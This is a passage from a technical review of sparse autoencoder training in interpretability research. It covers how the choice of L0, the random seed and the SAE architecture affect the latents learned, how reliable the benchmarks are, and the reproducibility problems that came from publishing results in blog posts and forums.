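One theory was that L1 keeps latents from firing often because it also penalizes their strong activations. The simplest form of this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty should remove the frequent latents too, but it didn't. The team had no better explanation and set the method aside.

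Anthropic published no figures for this experiment and doesn't mention blind rating. The result may also depend on other training choices, because JumpReLU SAEs trained with a tanh penalty detected known concepts well in *Sparse but Wrong*.

### How a wrong L0 produces wrong latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the most detailed account of how one setting can change what latents mean. They built toy data from five orthogonal features. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an input had two active features on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four.

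An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents picked up a negative component of it.

An SAE allowed too few latents per token can reduce its error by mixing correlated features in one latent. Suppose two features have strength 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE may use only one latent per token. Feature 1 is present on 80% of the tokens that contain feature 2. If the latent for feature 2 fires on all of these tokens and outputs (0, 1), it misses feature 1 on 80% of them, for an average squared error of 0.8. If it outputs (0.8, 1), the squared error is 0.04 on the tokens with feature 1 and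 0.64 on the rest, which averages 0.16. If the SAE could use two latents, a second one could supply feature 1 exactly when it was present, and mixing would only add error.

In the 50-feature toy model, whose true L0 is 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. Every latent in the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 mixed features together. Training at an L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many remained correct.

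The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows their true L0. SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b detected concepts best at an L0 of about 200, roughly the value the researchers had also estimated from their measure of mixing. Many released SAEs have an L0 below 100. There may be no single correct value, though, because at an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. *SAEBench* recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise, because a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret while a higher one improves reconstruction.

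### Different seeds, different latents

Comparing SAEs that differ only in random seed shows how much their latents depend on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

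The researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in the other eight.

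Latents shared between runs got higher automated interpretability scores on average, but some that weren't shared were also easy to interpret. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

Wider SAEs and larger values of k reduced the overlap, longer training increased it, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a similar pattern on GPT-2. In the table, stable latents have a close match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%. Every SAE has 16,384 latents.

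| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Some reports are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose's. The appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, describes training as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with over 90% overlap on GPT-2 used narrower SAEs with ReLU instead of TopK, which helps explain the difference.

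The choice of k can greatly affect how many latents recur across training seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m. About 64% of latents had a match in both other runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% did at k = 256, which is half the activation's dimension. Most latents at k = 256 rarely fired, but even among those that fired regularly, only about 16% had a match in both other runs.

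Longer training also produced a larger share of stable latents. At k = 64, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion, excluding latents that matched in only one of the two other runs. Many outside researchers have trained on a few hundred million tokens or fewer, so their latents may be more seed-dependent than those from longer runs.

### How much the unstable latents matter

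The GPT-2 study also contains good evidence for the view that training choices leave the main findings intact. The team switched off random sets of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

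An unstable latent rarely recurs in another run, but the unstable latents together occupy much the same part of activation space in each run. If twenty features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions describe that plane about equally well, and each run may produce a different set. A test of this explanation used synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of them in a shared plane. The latents for those 20 reappeared in other runs about 25% of the time, while the latents for the other 80 almost always reappeared.

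So SAEs trained with different seeds may capture much of the same information but divide it differently. This matters little to someone who uses the whole reconstruction, but more to someone who labels one latent and treats it as a unit of the model's computation. Training GPT-2 SAEs for longer reduced the problem, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Stability also doesn't prove that the features are correct. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, whether or not they correspond to concepts, and the most stable SAE in the table had the worst reconstruction. Advice to raise L0 seems to conflict with the finding that a larger k makes TopK latents less stable. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an L0 of 200 is 9% of the 2,304 entries in a Gemma-2-2B activation, while k = 64 is 12.5% of the 512 entries in Pythia-70m.

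### Whether better reconstruction predicts anything else

Most new SAE designs were accepted because they lowered reconstruction error at a given L0. *SAEBench* tested whether that also makes an SAE better at other things, comparing seven types of SAE on eight measures. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It was followed, in order, by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU SAEs.

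Matryoshka SAEs were only fifth on that list, but did best on five of the eight measures, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. One was sparse probing. The other four work as follows:

- Absorption measures gaps in general latents. A latent for words starting with S, for example, may fail on certain words because more specific latents have taken them over.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as the language spoken there.
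- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes a few latents to remove an unwanted association from a classifier.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unharmed.

Reconstruction was still relevant, since ReLU SAEs also did worst on several of these measures. But they were the best at detecting a concept from a single latent when their L0 was above 200. Widening an SAE generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka. An improvement in reconstruction error or L0 therefore doesn't reliably predict better results on these tasks.

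Training choices can make a larger difference on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. This is strong evidence that the type of SAE can determine which features are found, at least when features far outnumber dimensions. The result may not carry over to language models, because TopK and BatchTopK were nearly indistinguishable on GPT-2 in both stability and variance explained.

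### Noise in the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* casts doubt on some of the SAEBench rankings. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. On synthetic data, even at SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, an SAE with the exact true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin, who ran the audit, recommends avoiding both measures. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, but the audit did not cover absorption.

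In the audit, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. An ablation that finds no change in interpretability may therefore have been too noisy to detect one, so many apparent ties between recipes are weak evidence that the recipes find the same features.

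### Random transformers and random decoders

Another way to check a score is to apply it to a model where there should be little to find. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored latents from a randomized copy of their one-layer transformer. These latents got a higher median automated score than the real transformer's latents, but human raters scored them lower.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on several randomized versions. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

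Latents from trained and randomized transformers often got similar scores in the larger models, but in the smallest model those from the randomized versions scored lower. Scores were near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. A randomized transformer still responds consistently to the same token in the same context, so an SAE can learn latents for particular tokens. In the trained models, but not the randomized ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

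Heap and colleagues describe the 2023 control as a case where automated scores separated the two transformers. That description fits the control's human ratings better than its automated medians. Either way, a good average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Seed stability was a better test in the GPT-2 study, where the share of stable latents fell sharply when the transformer's weights were random, although automated scores could still be high.

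Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder vectors kept their random starting directions throughout training. In another, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, and in a third, the encoder stayed fixed. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
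|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If the scores drop so little when the decoder can hardly learn, they aren't evidence that a better training recipe finds truer directions. But the decoder in the second version can still learn a good deal, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. Even with a restricted decoder, the encoder can learn when each latent should fire.

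### Negative results on practical tasks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the results covered a safety-relevant probing task and agreed with two other studies. One found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. The other found that steering a model with SAEs worked less well than prompting. In the paper, Chanin takes these results as a sign that the standard measures overstate how useful SAEs are.

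Better training might have helped SAEs compete with supervised methods. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, and notes that earlier studies found SAEs did worse than supervised methods but didn't explain why. Its probing results got worse at low L0. But those results compare SAEs with one another, so they don't show whether an SAE with the best L0 would match an ordinary probe, a classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

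Mueller and colleagues trained SAEs under favourable conditions, on sentences built around just four concepts. Supervised probes still identified those concepts much better than the SAEs did, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Changing the best latent for one concept also often affected other concepts, although the latents had looked well separated in the earlier tests.

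Part of this gap probably comes from the training objective. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, whereas a probe is trained to find one chosen concept. A concept that accounts for little of the activation may therefore get no latent of its own, however well the other settings are chosen. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept to look for.

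## What publishing by blog post did for reproducibility

Few of the training choices in earlier chapters were published with a controlled test, probably in part because researchers often described them in blog posts, forum comments and code, where no reviewer asks for one.

### Where the advice appeared

Anthropic's interpretability team published an informal note on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), five months before its first SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team asks readers to treat the results in these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and warns that it may never write a paper about some of them. The recipes of April 2024 and January 2025 both came out in this series.

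The lab-meeting comparison suited a small field. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time jobs, 17 of them on its own team. Many early readers could probably ask the authors questions. The teams that later trained SAEs on weather and neutrino models were more likely to rely on the text alone.

Google DeepMind adopted the format in April 2024 for short reports that fell below its bar for a paper. It tried to state its confidence in each result and wrote that it would not stake its reputation on the reports.

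Individual researchers mostly used LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Conmy wrote up his ranking of training choices in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* a month after running the experiments, and explained there that he was publishing "messily rather than not at all". Nanda wrote *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* as the long version of a public comment on that paper, and released code that he called "scrappy".

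Some results were published only in replies to questions. In a forum comment, Rajamanoharan reported that replacing JumpReLU's L0 penalty with an L1 penalty worsened the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. He couldn't remember whether this version performed slightly better or slightly worse than a Gated SAE.

Advice also appeared in software documentation and chat groups. In an early version of its SAELens guide, Decode Research warned that the instructions might change often and sent users to a Slack group for help. Users can get quick answers in chat, but later readers will struggle to find or cite them.

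### Corrections and delays

| Claim | What happened next | Delay | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost gradients beat resampling (Anthropic, January 2024) | Bug in Anthropic's code; little gain on larger models | 1 month | Anthropic |
| The same claim | No meaningful gain after other changes to training | 2 months | Anthropic |
| The same claim | Published version usually did worse than resampling | 3 months | Google DeepMind |
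| Pruning and a change to Adam's beta1 help (Anthropic, February 2024) | No meaningful gain after other changes to training | 1 month | Anthropic |
| Ghost gradients made training much cheaper (Bloom, February 2024) | Misplaced ReLU in the code | About a day | An unnamed reader |
| Formula for initial decoder weights (Anthropic, January 2025) | Missing square root restored | Not stated | Not stated |
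| JumpReLU recipe offered to outside groups (Anthropic, January 2025) | Reproduced and added to SAELens | Later in 2025 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |

How quickly an error was found depended partly on who could see the code. Bloom had released his, so a reader could find the misplaced ReLU almost at once. Anthropic's ghost-gradient bug was in private code, so only Anthropic could find it. The team reported the bug within a month, although this weakened its own claim.

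The 2025 initialization formula was public, but readers had no code to check it against. The correction is undated, so people who implemented the recipe early can't tell which version they used unless they kept a copy.

Anthropic hoped the recipe it posted in 2025 would be "a useful starting point for external groups", but Chanin thought the lack of code and benchmarks had put most people off.

The table can include only errors someone noticed and reported, so it probably makes correction look faster than it usually was. For example, Conmy's post still says Anthropic trained on 20 billion tokens, although multiplying the step count by the batch size in Anthropic's appendix gives 8.2 billion.

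### A dispute over Bloom's figures

The comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* contain the most detailed public attempt to reproduce someone else's SAE scores. Another researcher evaluated two of Bloom's twelve SAEs with separate code. The L0 and L1 figures matched Bloom's, but the language model's loss with the SAE in place was much higher than Bloom had reported.

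Bloom and another researcher compared code to find out why their loss measurements differed. They first suspected padding tokens, a different text collection or activations from the wrong site. Logan Riggs found the cause. Bloom had measured the loss on passages of 128 tokens, while the other researcher had used passages of any length, and the reconstructions became much worse beyond 128 tokens. When the other researcher cut the passages to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

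The second researcher's own SAEs for Pythia-70m didn't have this problem. Commenters suspected that it came from the way GPT-2 represents position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so an SAE trained only on short passages gets no training on the vectors for later positions. Pythia encodes position differently. Bloom's list of settings includes λ, the learning rate and the number of training tokens, but not the passage length.

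The exchange exposed smaller mistakes on both sides. Bloom had computed variance explained without subtracting the mean activation, though correcting this barely changed his figures. The other researcher had counted live latents on only 8,192 tokens, too few to find latents that rarely fire. Both had averaged the squared error over the entries of each activation, so their reported errors were 768 and 512 times smaller than under the usual definition.

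Bloom's code also rescaled the squared error during training, which his post doesn't mention. One commenter described this as dividing by the variance of the activations, and another as dividing by a square root, which amounts to the length of the centred activation. The difference changes how a fixed λ acts when activations double in length:

| Error term in the loss | Error grows by | L1 term grows by | Pressure towards sparsity |
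|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 4 | 2 | Weaker |
| Divided by the length | 2 | 2 | Unchanged |
| Divided by the variance | 1 | 2 | Stronger |

Georg Lang's explanation for the rise in L0 across Bloom's twelve layers assumes that the first row is correct. If the released SAEs came from the code the commenters read, the explanation fails under either description, and later layers may simply use more latents per token. Neither commenter made this connection. Outside readers could not have noticed the problem without the released code.

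Corrections in the comments didn't always reach the post. Bloom called his reconstruction scores "pretty good". A reader objected that a loss increase of 0.3 is roughly the gap between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and Bloom agreed to qualify the statement. The post still has the original wording and still ranks ghost gradients first.

### What informal publication made possible

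The main benefit, besides speed, was that researchers published failures. In January 2024, Anthropic described its attempts to train SAEs on small networks (16 to 64 neurons per layer) that recognize handwritten digits. Many latents matched particular ways of writing a digit, but the team couldn't tell whether these were true features or clusters of similar images. The team gave up on the problem, which it had expected to be easier than working with language models.

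Google DeepMind reported two failures, partly to spare others the effort. The team wanted a fast way to test training methods on models whose true features are known. In one toy model, SAEs usually recovered every feature without resampling or ghost gradients, so the model was little use for comparing those techniques. The team also tried Tracr, which turns short programs into transformer weights. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimension, and forcing variables to share dimensions tended to change the program the transformer ran.

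In the same post, DeepMind tested three training changes from Anthropic's February list, about two months after Anthropic published them. It adopted only the change to beta1. One of the other two, allowing decoder vectors to be shorter than length one, made no difference to performance. A conference paper would have had little reason to include this result, but publishing it saves others from repeating the experiment.

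Informal posts can also contain proper evidence. Conmy published his code and training curves with his advice, and a reader commented that this was "something like 10x more useful" than the usual way of reporting such insights. The precision tests by chanind-goodfire are more extensive than any Anthropic published for either of its recipes.

### What readers could not check

The reader who praised Conmy's post was also criticizing the normal practice, in which a team lists its settings and says they help. Anthropic was open about the missing ablations in both its recipes, but readers still can't tell which settings they can safely drop, so each outside group has to repeat work that Anthropic may have partly done already.

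Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments because they have no access to its models' activations. They can only try a recipe on another model, and if the results are worse, the cause might be the recipe, the model or a mistake in the new code. DeepMind's study of ghost gradients therefore couldn't settle whether Anthropic's January comparison was right for Anthropic's own models and code.

Blog posts also scattered advice across pages that their authors revised unevenly. Anthropic later added notices above its sections on ghost gradients, pruning and beta1, each with a pointer to the March update. But its February 2024 section on the tanh penalty has no such notice and still ends by judging that the approach "no longer seems promising", although the January 2025 recipe uses a tanh penalty. The April 2024 recipe has no pointer to the 2025 one. Readers who find either page through a search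 engine can't tell from it that Anthropic has since replaced the advice.

### What two conference papers added

OpenAI's TopK paper appeared at ICLR and the Gated paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Both papers include tests of individual choices, tuned baselines and comparisons over a range of L0 values, all of which the recipes lack.

Peer review may not deserve much of the credit. Both papers were public before the conferences, and researchers were discussing one of the Gated paper's control experiments online while the paper was still a preprint. Writing for a conference may have encouraged the authors to run these tests whether or not a reviewer asked for them.

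The first version of the Gated paper left out the SAE widths and some of the learning rates. When a researcher at OpenAI asked for them in a forum discussion, the authors supplied them there and promised to add them to the paper.

OpenAI released code and trained SAEs for open models, so Delisle and Tan could test one of its GPT-2 SAEs in 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI can test its 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE, because GPT-4's activations are private.

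Both papers still have gaps. Readers can use the released code to see how OpenAI normalizes the AuxK error, but they can't use it to recover the dead-latent percentages missing from the paper's text. The Gated paper labels its confidence interval inconsistently, which reviewers missed.

Stevens, who is experienced in training sparse autoencoders, has found two papers, OpenAI's and *Gemma Scope*, to be the best references, though he still takes several settings from Anthropic's blog posts.

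### Proposals for reporting standards

No formal standard for reporting SAE training seems to exist. The closest thing is a suggestion from the researcher who had tried to reproduce Bloom's figures. This researcher proposed reporting the increase in loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths. The training length alone would give a fair test of the SAE, but a user who applied it to ordinary text would find that "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". For reconstruction, the researcher suggested using variance explained, or else computing the squared error by its usual definition.

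Bloom replied that he would train with longer passages and track the effect. There is little sign that the proposal spread. *SAEBench* uses passages of 128 tokens for its basic measurements. *Llama Scope* did test its autoencoders on documents eight times longer than those used in training, but nothing suggests that the proposal prompted the test.

*SAEBench* standardizes how people measure SAEs but not what they disclose about training. The configuration files of released SAEs come closer to standardizing disclosure, because they include settings that the authors didn't think worth mentioning. However, these files are hard to interpret without the version of the code that used them.

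Papers from 2026 still omit details that a reader would need, such as how Alibaba's team enforced its L0 targets or how Brzozowski and Chung initialized their standard encoders. The mismatches in earlier chapters suggest that papers should report the scale of the activations, whether the error is a sum or an average, the passage length, how λ and the learning rate change during training, the starting weights, and how many tokens a latent must go without firing to count as dead.
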